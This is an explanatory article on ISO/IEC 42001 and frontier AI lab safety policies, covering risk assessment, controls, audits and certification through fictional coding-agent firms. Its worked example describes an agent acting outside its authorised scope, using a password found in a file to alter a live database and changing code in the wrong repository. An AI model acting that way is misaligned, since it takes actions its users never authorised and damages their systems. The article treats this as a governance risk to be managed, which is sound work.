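# Standardised management systems for AI safety: ISO/IEC 42001 and lab safety policies

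## What management systems and lab safety policies are

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its work with artificial intelligence. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023, and an outside auditor can certify a company that meets its requirements. A lab safety policy is a document that a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) writes for itself, stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

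Many of the same companies use both. Anda Bologa, writing in 2026 for CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, names Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders of the certificate. All of these groups except IBM had also published a lab safety policy by December 2025, going by the list in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). (METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.)

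### The management system and its cycle

*Information technology* (ISO/IEC, 2023), the text of ISO/IEC 42001, defines a management system as a "set of interrelated or interacting elements of an organization to establish policies and objectives", together with the processes for achieving them. The elements include the organisation's structure, roles and responsibilities, planning and operation. For example, a hospital with a policy on infections, a target for reducing them, a nurse in charge, a handwashing routine and a monthly count has a management system for infection, even if the staff don't call it that. An AI management system is a management system for developing, providing or using AI.

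Management systems follow a cycle known as plan-do-check-act. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, describes the steps as drawing up a plan from data, carrying it out, collecting more data to monitor it, then acting on the findings and adjusting the plan where needed.

Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants. Its managers decide that someone must compare the error rates for men and women before any update is released, and they give the task to a named engineer (plan). The engineer runs the comparison before each release and files the result (do). Some months later, an internal auditor reviews the files on twenty releases and finds that three have no comparison (check). The auditor records a nonconformity, meaning a requirement that the firm has not fulfilled. ISO/IEC define corrective action as action that removes the cause of a nonconformity and prevents a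 recurrence, so the firm has to do more than run the three missing tests. It finds that urgent fixes are released by a route that bypasses testing, and closes that route (act). The managers then use what they learned when they plan again.

ISO (2019), in guidance on its quality standard, applies the cycle to the whole management system, to single processes and to operational activities. In the example, the engineer completes a small cycle with every release, while senior management completes a larger, slower one that reviews whether comparing error rates is still the right rule.

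### Process, product and performance

The auditor in that example found that a record was missing but never learned whether the software treats women fairly. This is typical of a process standard, which covers how an organisation works, and it is the most important thing to know about ISO/IEC 42001.

Other standards apply to products. For example, international standards for hair dryers can set requirements for the appliance itself, such as its insulation or the temperature at which it switches off. A testing laboratory can buy a hair dryer in a shop and test it without contacting the manufacturer.

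A performance standard sets a required result and leaves the means open. Anthropic (2023) set one in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising not to deploy a model at the third of its safety levels until thorough red-teaming found no risk of catastrophe. In red-teaming, testers attack a model to see what harmful behaviour they can draw out. The company wrote that higher levels might require a "demonstrated inability to elicit catastrophic risks", as opposed to "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming". A developer can keep a commitment to red-team by running the tests, whatever they find, but whether it meets the stricter requirement depends on how the model behaves.

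Lab safety policies mix the two kinds of demand, while ISO/IEC 42001 deals almost entirely with process. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, notes that the standard governs an organisation's processes rather than any particular system's entry to the market, so the definition of an unacceptable risk has to come from context, a contract or the law. Each organisation sets its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, which means two companies with very different appetites for risk could both conform. Bologa similarly tells buyers that the certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT answers accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude. Older management system standards have the same limit. A text from ANAB, an American accreditation body, describes the requirements for a quality management system as "complementary to requirements for products and services",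 meaning that they do not replace those requirements.

A process standard is probably second best where somebody can measure the result, but with AI this is often difficult. ISO/IEC point to systems that keep learning and so change their behaviour during use. An earlier test result may no longer hold for such a system. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that affirmative evidence of a model's safety was "generally not possible today". When nobody can yet specify what makes a product safe, a rule for how to keep investigating is useful, provided that readers of the certificate do not mistake it for a finding about the product.

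### From quality management to AI

ISO issued the first of its ISO 9000 standards on quality management in 1987. Within that family, organisations seek certification against ISO 9001, which became the model for later standards. ANSI's *ISO 9001:2026*, an American standards body's introduction to the newest edition, reports that the standard reaches over one million organisations in 189 countries. ISO applied the approach to environmental management in 1996 with ISO 14001.

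The management system standard for information security originated in Britain, where the British Standards Institution (BSI) published BS 7799, a catalogue of some 127 controls, in 1995. A control is any measure that maintains or modifies a risk, such as a review, a test or a limit on access. BSI at first marked some controls as key, but users and academics objected. In the 1998 revision, BSI dropped the distinction and encouraged each organisation to assess its own risks and choose controls accordingly. The international successor, ISO/IEC 27001, keeps this approach, as does ISO/IEC 42001. Under both, an organisation justifies its choice of controls in a document called the statement of applicability.

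Until 2012, each committee arranged its management system standards in its own way, which made it harder for a company to follow several. ISO then agreed a common structure with identical clause numbers, clause titles and core definitions. ISO/IEC 42001 uses this structure. Its requirements cover the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement, roughly in the order of the plan-do-check-act cycle. A company that already manages its information security under ISO/IEC 27001 will recognise the layout and can extend its existing system to cover AI. The common structure has also made it easy to produce management system standards for many subjects, and ISO now has them for bribery, cocoa and adventure tourism as well as AI. CEN, the European standards committee, adopted ISO/IEC 42001 without modification in March 2026.

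### The first lab safety policies

Lab safety policies have a much shorter history and began outside the standards bodies. In 2023 ARC Evals (now METR) was developing the idea that an AI company should say in advance which model abilities would require it to strengthen its protections. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms, with stricter precautions at each higher level. Two terms from this work remain in use. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability that triggers a response, and a safeguard is the protection required at that threshold.

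Around the same time, before Britain's AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November, ministers were encouraging companies to publish their safety policies. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) gives the reasons as transparency and the sharing of good practice. Anthropic used the occasion to explain why AI needs such a protocol when other industries manage without one. It asked readers to imagine that each new model of car had some chance of spontaneously developing a dangerous new power, such as accelerating to supersonic speed. The maker would have to keep checking for such powers and would want to decide beforehand what to do if it found one.

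When governments and companies met again, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Google, Naver of South Korea and Zhipu.ai of China. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already released a detailed policy. The rest promised to publish one by the next summit, in France.

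*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) contains eight commitments. Signatories agree to assess the risks of their models before deployment and, as appropriate, during training. They also agree to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and to explain how they will stay below them. If no mitigation is sufficient, they promise not to develop or deploy the model at all. The remaining commitments are more like a management system. Companies agree to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources, to keep their internal governance under review, and to take account of emerging international standards. They also agree to tell the public how they implement the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to its benefit.

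The commitments were voluntary. Four more companies joined later, and by METR's count, twelve of the twenty had published a policy by December 2025. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories without one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

Researchers have since begun to consider management system standards and lab safety policies together. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares the companies' policies with existing standards to recommend what a future risk management standard for frontier AI should contain.

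### Who does what

SC 42, the artificial intelligence subcommittee of the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology, wrote ISO/IEC 42001. National standards bodies take part in such committees. After publication, the subcommittee has no further role until the next revision, and ISO does not inspect companies or award certificates.

Certification bodies, which are private firms such as BSI, do that work. A company can audit itself or its suppliers, but only an audit by an independent third party can lead to a certificate. According to ISO's *What’s the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* (MSS stands for management system standard), certification is possible only against a standard that contains requirements, not one that only offers guidance.

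Accreditation bodies check that certification bodies are competent and impartial. Britain's is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which accredited BSI for ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2026, two years after the standard appeared. This was the first such accreditation under the service's scheme.

The developer builds the management system, runs it and produces the evidence. Regulators are not part of this arrangement, but they write laws that may or may not give weight to a certificate.

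For a lab safety policy, most of these roles are unfilled. The developer writes the rules, applies them, and mostly judges its own compliance. METR found some accountability measure in all twelve policies, such as oversight by a board or outside experts, but the developer chooses its overseers and no accreditation body vets them. Governments announced the Seoul commitments without taking any power to enforce them, though California has since legally required large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

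### Why write it down, and what may go wrong

The simplest argument for codifying safety practice is that it preserves what staff have learned. People leave, and in a fast-growing company most of the staff joined after the colleagues who worked out how to test a model. Later teams can still follow a written procedure and check the results of past tests.

Putting rules in writing also establishes who is responsible for what. ISO/IEC 42001 requires top management to make someone responsible for ensuring that the AI management system conforms to the standard and for reporting on its performance. If something goes wrong, there is a written record and a named person who was responsible. Anthropic gave "clear expectations and accountability" as an aim of its first policy, and publishing the policy makes the company answerable to people outside it.

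Written policies also let outsiders compare organisations. METR compared twelve policies and reported that eight of them state conditions for halting a model's development, a count nobody could have made from private assurances. Audits also depend on written criteria, since ISO/IEC define an audit as a way of gathering evidence to determine how far an organisation fulfils certain criteria. An auditor can check whether an organisation followed a rule to compare error rates before every release, but cannot check a statement like "We take fairness seriously".

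A company can keep every document and pass every audit that a rule demands while its work, or the results of that work, stay the same. This is called ceremonial compliance, and it can happen without bad faith. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, described one way it can happen when he said in VentureBeat's *Anthropic's new policy takes aim at catastrophic AI risks* that a company that both releases models and tests them for safety feels "a temptation to make the tests too easy". Vague wording can also lead to it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve companies' policies, found commitments so vague that a reader can hardly determine whether the company has kept them.

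The opposite worry is that people will follow the procedure too faithfully. Frontier AI research moves quickly, and a test designed for last year's models may miss what matters in this year's or delay harmless work. Anthropic declined in 2023 to define its higher safety levels in advance because the definitions "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". ISO/IEC acknowledge the need to balance governance with innovation but leave each organisation to decide how. But Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London AI video company, told Bologa that rigid laws like the EU's AI Act struggle to keep pace with the technology, whereas standards had given his firm a structure to work with.

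Measures that keep a safety policy from becoming a formality can also make it more rigid. Anthropic required its board to approve every change to its policy, to guard against tests gradually becoming easier. McCandlish admitted that this could slow the company's response to a new danger.

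## How ISO/IEC 42001 works, requirement by requirement

The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 fill only twelve pages. They appear in clauses 4 to 10 and are followed by 34 pages of annexes. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the international text unchanged. In the clauses, "shall" marks a requirement, while "should", which is common in the annexes, marks advice. ISO/IEC note that the order of the clauses doesn't reflect their importance or the order in which to implement them, though a company starting from nothing would meet them roughly in sequence.

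This section uses an imaginary company, Alder, as an example. Alder has sixty staff and sells a coding agent, an AI system that reads a customer's code, changes it and runs commands to test the changes. Alder buys access to the underlying model from a frontier developer rather than training its own. Its managers worry that the agent will act outside its authorised scope. For instance, a customer might ask the agent to fix a bug in one program, and the agent might use a password it finds in a file to alter a live database.

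### Context, scope and leadership

Clause 4 requires Alder to identify the circumstances in which it operates, which can include applicable laws, regulators' guidance, competitors, contracts and the intended purpose of its product. Alder must also determine whether climate change is a relevant issue, which is probably quick for a company that sells a coding agent.

Alder then determines its role in AI, which can be provider, producer, customer, partner or several of these. Gierl (2026), in *ISO 42001*, an article for the audit firm Schellman, identifies this step as one that distinguishes the standard from ISO's other frameworks. The role affects which requirements and controls apply. Alder provides AI to its users and is a customer of the model's developer, so it has little to document about training data but much to document about its supplier.

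The company also lists its interested parties, such as customers and the people whose records are in customers' databases, and notes what they require. It then decides which of those requirements its management system will address.

Finally, Alder sets the scope, or boundary, of its management system, which includes the coding agent but not a tool that its own recruiters use. Where the scope covers only part of a company, ISO/IEC 42001 defines "organization" as that part and "top management" as the people who run it. A frontier developer could therefore build a conforming management system that covers its chatbot but not the research group that trains the next model. It would have to document the scope and consider its context and interested parties, but no clause requires the scope to include any particular activity.

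Clause 5, on leadership, requires top management to provide resources, assign responsibilities and build the AI management system's requirements into the company's ordinary business processes. Top management must also establish an AI policy that suits the organisation's purpose, provides a framework for setting objectives, and includes commitments to meet applicable requirements and keep improving the management system. The company decides what to promise about safety in the policy. Alder's managers write that the agent will do only what a customer has authorised.

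### Risk assessment

Alder must decide which risks it will accept before scoring any risk. Clause 6.1.1 requires these risk criteria but gives no values for them.

Clause 6.1.2 then requires a risk assessment process that can produce consistent, valid and comparable results when repeated. Alder identifies its risks, determines the level of each from its consequences and likelihood, and compares those levels with its criteria to decide which risks to treat first.

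ISO/IEC define risk as the "effect of uncertainty", and the effect may be good or bad. This explains the odd phrase in the clause about risks that "aid or prevent" the achievement of objectives. Safety engineers usually use "risk" to mean only harm. An organisation may adopt that narrower meaning, which is probably more useful for a coding agent.

The analysis must cover consequences for individuals and societies as well as for the company. For Alder, this includes people it has no contract with, such as its customers' own customers. The clause requires a realistic likelihood only "where applicable", so a company could omit it for risks with no track record, where any figure would be a guess. However, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, tells applicants that the process must include an assessment of likelihood.

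Alder scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for consequence. For likelihood, 2 means about once a year, 3 about once a month and 4 about once a week. For consequence, 3 means damage that a customer can repair within a day, and 4 means a leak or an outage that harms the customer's own users. Alder multiplies the two scores and treats any risk that scores 10 or more. These numbers are all illustrative and don't come from the standard.

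In a pilot, the agent acted outside its scope in 3 of 12,000 tasks. Alder expects 20,000 tasks a month, which at that rate would mean five such actions, so it scores the likelihood at 4. The worst of the three actions reached a live database, so Alder also scores the consequence at 4. Multiplying the two scores gives 16, above the limit of 10.

The method has a weakness that matters more for larger risks. A catastrophe that Alder expects less than once a year would score 1 for likelihood and 5 for consequence, which multiply to 5. A nuisance that happens every month could score 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequence, which multiply to 6. Alder's criteria would accept both and rank the nuisance higher. Alder could add a rule that it always treats risks with the worst consequences, but it can conform to the standard without one.

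An organisation can turn to ISO/IEC 23894, a guide to AI risk management published in February 2023, for help with such choices. ISO/IEC based it on ISO 31000, the general guide to risk management, and kept the same clause structure. The guide covers how to define risk criteria and how to identify, analyse, evaluate and treat risks. It adds lists of common AI objectives and sources of risk, and an example of how risk management fits the stages of an AI system's life. Because AI can have far-reaching effects, it also recommends that organisations seek dialogue with diverse groups inside and outside the company. For several general principles, the entry under AI is only "No specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018". The guide is not binding, so Alder can still decide for itself whether to set its limit at 10.

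### Risk treatment, Annex A and the statement of applicability

Clause 6.1.3 covers what to do about the risks. In ordinary practice, a company can avoid a risk by dropping the activity, reduce it, share it through a contract or insurance, or accept it. Alder decides to reduce this one and determines which controls it needs. It then compares its list with Annex A to check that it hasn't left out any necessary controls.

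Annex A is a reference list of controls. The Bureau of Indian Standards text lists 38, in nine groups. Dhiman and Gierl also give 38, but GSDC's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Primer* gives 37.

| Group in Annex A | Controls | Examples of what they cover |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | An AI policy and its regular review |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Roles; a process for reporting concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Records of data, tools, computing and staff skills |
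| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | Effects on individuals, groups and societies |
| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Testing, deployment, monitoring, event logs |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Quality, origin and preparation of data |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | User information; communication of incidents |
| A.9 Use | 3 | Use of the system as intended |
| A.10 Third parties and customers | 3 | Division of responsibilities; suppliers |

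Each group has one stated objective except the life cycle group, which has two, so there are ten in all, though Dhiman counts nine. The data group's objective, for example, is that the organisation understands the role and effects of data in its AI systems.

Twenty-five of the 38 controls require the organisation to document something, such as a deployment plan or its criteria for preparing data. A typical one, the control on testing (A.6.2.4), requires the organisation to define and document its measures for verifying and validating an AI system and to specify criteria for their use, but it doesn't set a particular test or passing score.

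Annex B gives advice on each control, and some of it is more demanding than the controls themselves. For reporting concerns, for example, it recommends options for confidentiality or anonymity, qualified staff with powers to investigate, and effective protection from reprisals. For testing, it suggests setting acceptable error rates and release criteria. ISO/IEC label the annex normative, which normally means it forms part of the requirements, but the text uses "should" almost throughout. An organisation must consider the guidance when it implements its controls, but may then modify it or substitute its own approach without justifying that choice.

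Alder picks several controls from Annex A. Before each release, it will run 500 tasks that tempt the agent to leave the customer's repository, the store of code where it has permission to work. It will log every command, and an engineer will review the logs weekly. Its contracts will state who sets the agent's permissions. Alder expects to achieve most with a credential that opens only the named repository and a rule that a person must approve any command reaching beyond it. Neither measure has a direct counterpart in Annex A, though Annex B mentions human reviewers with authority to override a system's decisions. ISO/IEC 42001 allows for such cases, since Annex A isn't exhaustive and organisations can design their own controls.

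The company records these decisions, with its reasons, in the statement of applicability. An extract from Alder's might read as follows.

| Control | Included | Alder's reason |
|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.4 Verification and validation | Yes | Tests before release can reveal attempts to leave the repository |
| A.6.2.8 Event logs | Yes | Staff cannot find an out-of-scope action without a record of commands |
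| A.7.6 Data preparation | No | Alder neither trains models nor prepares data for them |
| A.8.4 Communication of incidents | Yes | Customers need prompt notice to repair damage |
| A.10.3 Suppliers | Yes | The agent depends on another company's model |
| Own control: restricted credential | Yes | It prevents most out-of-scope actions whatever the model attempts |
| Own control: human approval | Yes | Some legitimate tasks need wider access |

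Alder also writes a treatment plan. Alder estimates that the controls will lower the likelihood from 4 to 2 and leave the consequence at 4, for a score of 8. This is the residual risk, the risk that remains after treatment. The designated managers must approve both the plan and the acceptance of the residual risk, so Alder's head of engineering signs off on both.

### Impact assessment

Clause 6.1.4 requires a separate process for assessing what an AI system could do to individuals, groups and societies. The assessment must cover deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take account of the setting in which people use the system. The organisation must then consider the results in its risk assessment.

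The separate exercise is useful because a company's list of risks tends to start from its own worries. Alder's list began with the risk that its product might exceed its instructions. When its staff consider foreseeable misuse, they notice the opposite danger, that a customer might authorise the agent to break into someone else's systems. The restricted credential doesn't help if the customer supplies stolen passwords. Alder adds this as a second risk and scores it separately.

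Annex B suggests considering a system's effects on people's legal position, life opportunities, well-being and human rights, with attention to the needs of children, elderly people and workers. Its examples of effects on society include election misinformation, greenhouse gas emissions and bias in criminal justice.

ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), is also a guidance document and gives more detailed advice. It covers when to carry out an assessment, who should do it, how to analyse the results and how to fit assessments into other management processes. ISO (2025) recommends assessments from design through to monitoring after release, with updates as needed.

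One part of ISO/IEC 42005 covers setting thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses. Alder might classify work on hospital software as sensitive and require a senior engineer to approve it. These thresholds depend on what people use the system for, unlike the capability thresholds in lab safety policies, which depend on what a model can do.

### Support and operation

Clause 7 covers what the management system needs to run. Alder must provide resources and make sure that people whose work affects its AI performance are competent, with evidence to show it. Everyone working under its control, including contractors, must know about the AI policy and the implications of not conforming. Alder must also decide what to communicate, when, how and to whom, and keep its documents current, protected and available to those who need them. The amount of documentation can vary with the size of the organisation,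 the complexity of its processes and the competence of its people, so Alder, with sixty people, doesn't need as much as a multinational.

Clause 6.2 also requires Alder to set objectives, which must be measurable "if practicable". Alder aims for no more than one out-of-scope action per quarter.

Under clause 8, the company implements its planned controls, monitors whether they work, and keeps enough records to give confidence that its processes ran as planned. It repeats the risk assessment at planned intervals and whenever significant changes are proposed or occur. The standard doesn't define "significant". The clause also makes Alder responsible for controlling relevant products and services that it buys. This matters for any firm that builds on another company's model, because the supplier can change much of the agent's behaviour by replacing the model. Annex B advises organisations to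 require corrective action from a supplier whose system doesn't perform as intended, though a firm of sixty people may have little power to insist.

### Monitoring, audit and correction

Clause 9.1 requires an organisation to decide what to monitor and measure, how, and when, and to evaluate the results. Davies, in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, a summary for privacy professionals, points out how much freedom this gives. Alder could have counted customer complaints, but it chose to count out-of-scope actions because they measure the risk more directly.

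In the third month after launch, the weekly log review turns up two such actions. Both occurred at customers who had just connected the agent to their ticketing system, where staff report faults. Alder had released this connection a week earlier. The connection's credential gave the agent access to every repository the customer owned, and the agent changed code in the wrong one.

The two actions break Alder's objective, but neither is in itself a nonconformity with ISO/IEC 42001, which doesn't require an AI system to stay within its scope. Alder must consider corrective action because its controls have not achieved the intended result. An internal auditor finds the nonconformity when she asks for the risk assessment of the new connection and nobody has made one. Clause 8.2 required it, assuming the connection was a significant change.

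Internal audits, under clause 9.2, check whether the management system conforms to the standard and to the organisation's own requirements, and whether the organisation implements and maintains it effectively. The auditors must be objective and impartial, so a small company may need to borrow an engineer from another team or hire someone from outside. The audit still counts as internal in either case. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) breaks clauses 4 to 10 into separate obligations and derives 159 audit questions from them.

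Under Clause 10.2, Alder first controls the problem and deals with its consequences by withdrawing the credential, informing the two customers and helping them restore their code. It then looks for the cause and finds that the product team had regarded the connection as a minor feature because Alder had never said which changes were significant. Next, it checks its six other connections for the same problem and finds that one also has too broad a credential.

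To remove the cause, Alder defines any change to the agent's credentials as significant and updates its release software to reject any such change submitted without a risk assessment. Alder must also check later whether this worked, and keep records of the nonconformity, the actions and their results.

Three months after the correction, top management holds the review that clause 9.3 requires. It considers audit results, measurements, nonconformities, changes in circumstances and opportunities to improve. The agent has completed 60,000 tasks since the correction without an out-of-scope action. At the pilot's rate, it would have taken about 15 such actions, so something has clearly improved.

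The managers approved a likelihood score of 2, meaning about once a year, before launch, but the results support a 3. When an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, a common rule of thumb puts its highest plausible rate at 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. For 60,000 clean tasks, that is 1 in 20,000, or one action a month at Alder's volume. To justify a 2, Alder would need about 720,000 clean tasks, which would take three years.

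With a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 4, the risk scores 12, again above the limit. The managers order hourly backups of everything the agent can reach, so that a customer can undo any damage within a day. This lowers the consequence to 3 and the score to 9, which they accept. ISO/IEC ask for monitoring methods that ensure valid results, as applicable, but set no level of confidence. Less careful managers could have looked at three months without an incident, kept the original score of 8 and probably passed their next audit.

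### A second company with a higher tolerance for risk

Birch sells an almost identical agent to similar customers. Its pilot gives the same scores, 4 for likelihood and 4 for consequence. But Birch's managers want to grow quickly and believe that customers should protect their own databases, so they have set the limit at 20. The risk scores 16, which is acceptable under that limit, so Birch does without the restricted credential, the human approval and the tests before release.

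Birch can still conform to the standard. It has set risk criteria and compared the risk with them, as clauses 6.1.1 and 6.1.2 require. In its statement of applicability, it excludes the control on testing because it judged the control unnecessary in its risk assessment, a reason the standard expressly allows. A designated manager accepts the risk score of 16 and signs for it.

The standard still requires Birch to assess the possible consequences for people outside the company, consider the results and document them. Birch must monitor its agent, audit itself and repeat the assessment when something significant changes. It must also commit to meeting applicable requirements, so a law or a contract could forbid what its own criteria permit. Because the risk assessment has to be in line with the AI policy, Birch would be in difficulty if its policy contained Alder's promise that the agent does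 only what customers authorise, but it could avoid this by promising less.

The obvious criticism, that organisations choose the risk limits they must meet, is largely correct, but a frank record of an accepted risk still has some value. After an accident, Birch could hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable, and the manager who signed would have to explain the decision. The record is less useful to a customer comparing the two companies beforehand. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the necessary controls to be available to interested parties only "as appropriate", and no clause requires an organisation to publish its risk criteria, so Alder's limit of 10 and Birch's limit of 20 may both remain internal.

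Controls that conform to ISO/IEC 42001 can also differ in how well a company carries them out. Surve and colleagues built a method that adds scores for matters such as monitoring and improvement to the findings of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, and tried it on an invented operator of autonomous vehicles. In this example, 89.9 per cent of the audit entries conformed, but only 34.3 per cent of the conforming entries reached the method's category of high assurance. Other ways of defining the category gave between 22.4 and 46.2 per cent. Because the researchers made up both the company and the scoring scheme, the figures don't measure how often real companies fall short. They illustrate how an audit entry can conform while the practice behind it is weak for the risk involved.

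### What the standard leaves out

Alder and Birch made three decisions that shaped everything else: what to include in the scope, how much risk to accept, and which controls to use. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how organisations make and record these decisions but leaves the choices to them.

ISO/IEC 42001 also lacks the main elements of a lab safety policy, such as capability thresholds and required tests for dangerous abilities like helping someone to build a weapon. Annex C lists eleven possible objectives, including safety, and seven sources of risk, including the level of automation and complacency about mature technology, but organisations don't have to use either list.

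The standard also has no rule for when to withhold a system or take it out of service. The nearest provision is the control on deployment (A.6.2.5), under which an organisation ensures that "appropriate requirements" are met before it deploys a system, but the organisation writes those requirements itself. If a system fails its evaluation, Annex B advises the organisation to reconsider or manage the deficiencies, and elsewhere it mentions plans for restoring an earlier version or turning off features. NIST, the American standards agency, compared its own AI risk framework with the final draft of the standard and matched the safe decommissioning of AI systems to the guidance on operation and monitoring. In the published standard, that guidance covers monitoring, repairs, updates and support, but gives no criteria for taking a system out of service.

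The stated reason for this openness is that the standard must be "applicable to any organization, regardless of size, type and nature". A dental practice that uses AI to read X-rays, a bank that scores loans and a frontier developer can all adopt it. ISO/IEC say they deliberately avoid specific guidance on management processes so that each organisation can combine the standard with other frameworks and its own experience. In Annex D, they encourage organisations to use the standard alongside those for particular fields, such as ISO 13485 for medical devices. Davies finds the standard "light on detail" and thinks this will suit organisations already developing their own frameworks but disappoint those looking for a complete template.

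The argument is a good reason not to impose the same requirements on every organisation. A dentist should not have to test an AI system that reads X-rays for knowledge of biological weapons, and no single figure for acceptable risk would suit both the dentist and the bank. The argument is less convincing as a reason for leaving such tests out of Annex A, because organisations can exclude any control there if they give a reason. If the annex had included a control on testing for dangerous abilities, the dentist could easily have justified excluding it, while a frontier developer would have struggled to. The omission may have more to do with timing, since ISO and IEC published the standard three months after the first lab safety policy, when there was little established practice to draw on.

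A frontier developer can fill the gap itself by adopting capability thresholds as its risk criteria and including a stopping rule in its deployment requirements. Internal auditors would then have to check these rules, because clause 9.2 covers an organisation's own requirements for its management system as well as those of the standard. A breach would be a nonconformity. However, the developer could relax the rules later, because clause 6.3 requires only that it carry out changes to the management system "in a planned manner".

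## How certification is carried out and what a certificate shows

If Alder or Birch announced that it follows ISO/IEC 42001, customers would have only the company's word for it. A certificate adds the judgement of an outside firm, the certification body, which the company chooses and pays. Two standards govern its work. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to the certification of any management system, whether for quality, security or AI. ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO/IEC (2025) published in July 2025, adds requirements for audits against ISO/IEC 42001.

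### From application to certificate

Alder first describes its work to the certification body so that both sides can agree on the length of the audit. NSAI, Ireland's standards authority, which also sells certification, calculates an initial length from the number of employees involved in the AI systems' life cycle. It then adjusts that length by percentages for regulated sectors, complex systems, sensitive uses and reliance on third parties.

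*Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide from the audit firm Sensiba, gives a table of starting values for audit time that it attributes to ISO/IEC 42006. If 40 of Alder's 60 staff work on the coding agent, the table gives six auditor days for a provider of AI, or 11.5 if the company has several roles. Audit time rises much more slowly than headcount. An AI producer with ten people gets five days, or half a day per person, while one with 175 people gets 13 days, or about 36 minutes per person. If the trend continues, a frontier developer with thousands of staff will have a longer audit than Alder but much less audit time per person.

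Before the audit, the certification body must also ask whether Alder will withhold anything confidential, such as source code, raw data or records of how its controls work. It then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without that material. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the two sides agree on access. This is likely to matter more for frontier developers, because details of how they test a model's knowledge of biological weapons may be dangerous to share.

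In stage 1, the auditors review Alder's documents, its scope, the commitment of its management and the design of its controls, mostly by reading, and point out gaps. For instance, Alder's statement of applicability might include the control on suppliers even though Alder has no procedure for it. Alder can write one before stage 2.

In stage 2, the auditors examine whether people follow the documented processes and whether those processes work. They interview engineers, watch one of them review the weekly logs, and sample recent changes to the agent to see whether each has a risk assessment. They are auditing the management system, so they wouldn't normally test the agent themselves.

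ISO/IEC 17021-1 classes a nonconformity as major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and as minor if it doesn't. If Alder's engineer skipped the log review for two weeks in August, that would probably be minor. If nobody had reviewed the logs since launch, it would be major, because Alder would have no reliable way to learn that its agent had acted outside its scope. Several minor nonconformities under the same requirement can also amount to a major nonconformity.

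Before issuing a certificate, the certification body must verify that Alder has corrected any major nonconformity and dealt with its cause. For a minor one, it only has to accept Alder's plan to do this, so a company can receive a certificate while some known minor faults remain uncorrected. People who took no part in the audit make the final decision on certification.

Birch could pass the same audit. The auditors could ask how its managers chose a risk limit of 20, but they would have no grounds for refusing a certificate just because they thought the limit was reckless.

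A certificate normally lasts three years. Auditors carry out shorter surveillance audits, which cover only part of the system, at least once per calendar year except in the year of recertification. The first must take place within twelve months of the certification decision, according to IAS (2021), an American accreditation body. At the end of the cycle, the auditors examine the whole system again. They can also visit at short notice to follow up a complaint or a significant change.

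If a company persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or refuses a surveillance audit, the certification body suspends its certificate. The company usually has up to six months to fix the problem. If it doesn't, the certification body withdraws the certificate or removes the failing part of the business from the certificate's scope.

An AI developer may release several models between yearly visits. A certified company must tell its certification body about major changes to its management system, but a new model may not count as such a change.

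### Auditors and accreditation

ISO/IEC 42006 requires each auditor to have a university education or equivalent professional training. Auditors also need at least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, including a year related to AI, and 24 hours of training in this kind of audit. In the past five years, they must have spent at least ten days auditing other management systems or completed at least three such audits.

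Between them, the team's members must also know every control in Annex A and have the skills for the client's technical area, which may be a field such as natural language processing or an application such as fraud detection. They must be able to trace signs of a serious incident to the part of the management system responsible.

A year of AI work is probably enough to follow Alder's release tests. It is not much preparation for judging whether a frontier developer's test for dangerous abilities was hard enough, though a certification body can add outside technical experts to the team. The profession is also new. Until the end of 2027, a certification body may appoint team leaders who have experience of three information security audits instead of three AI audits. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic obtained their certificates before ISO/IEC 42006 was published.

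Accreditation bodies check that certification bodies meet these requirements. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), the form that India's accreditation body uses, lists each clause of both standards. For each clause, the applicant names the document that addresses it, and NABCB's assessors mark the entry yes or no and add comments. Accreditation therefore starts with a review of documents, much like Alder's own stage 1. Accreditation bodies also visit the certification body's offices and accompany its auditors to a client, which should tell them more about the quality of the work, but they don't repeat the audits.

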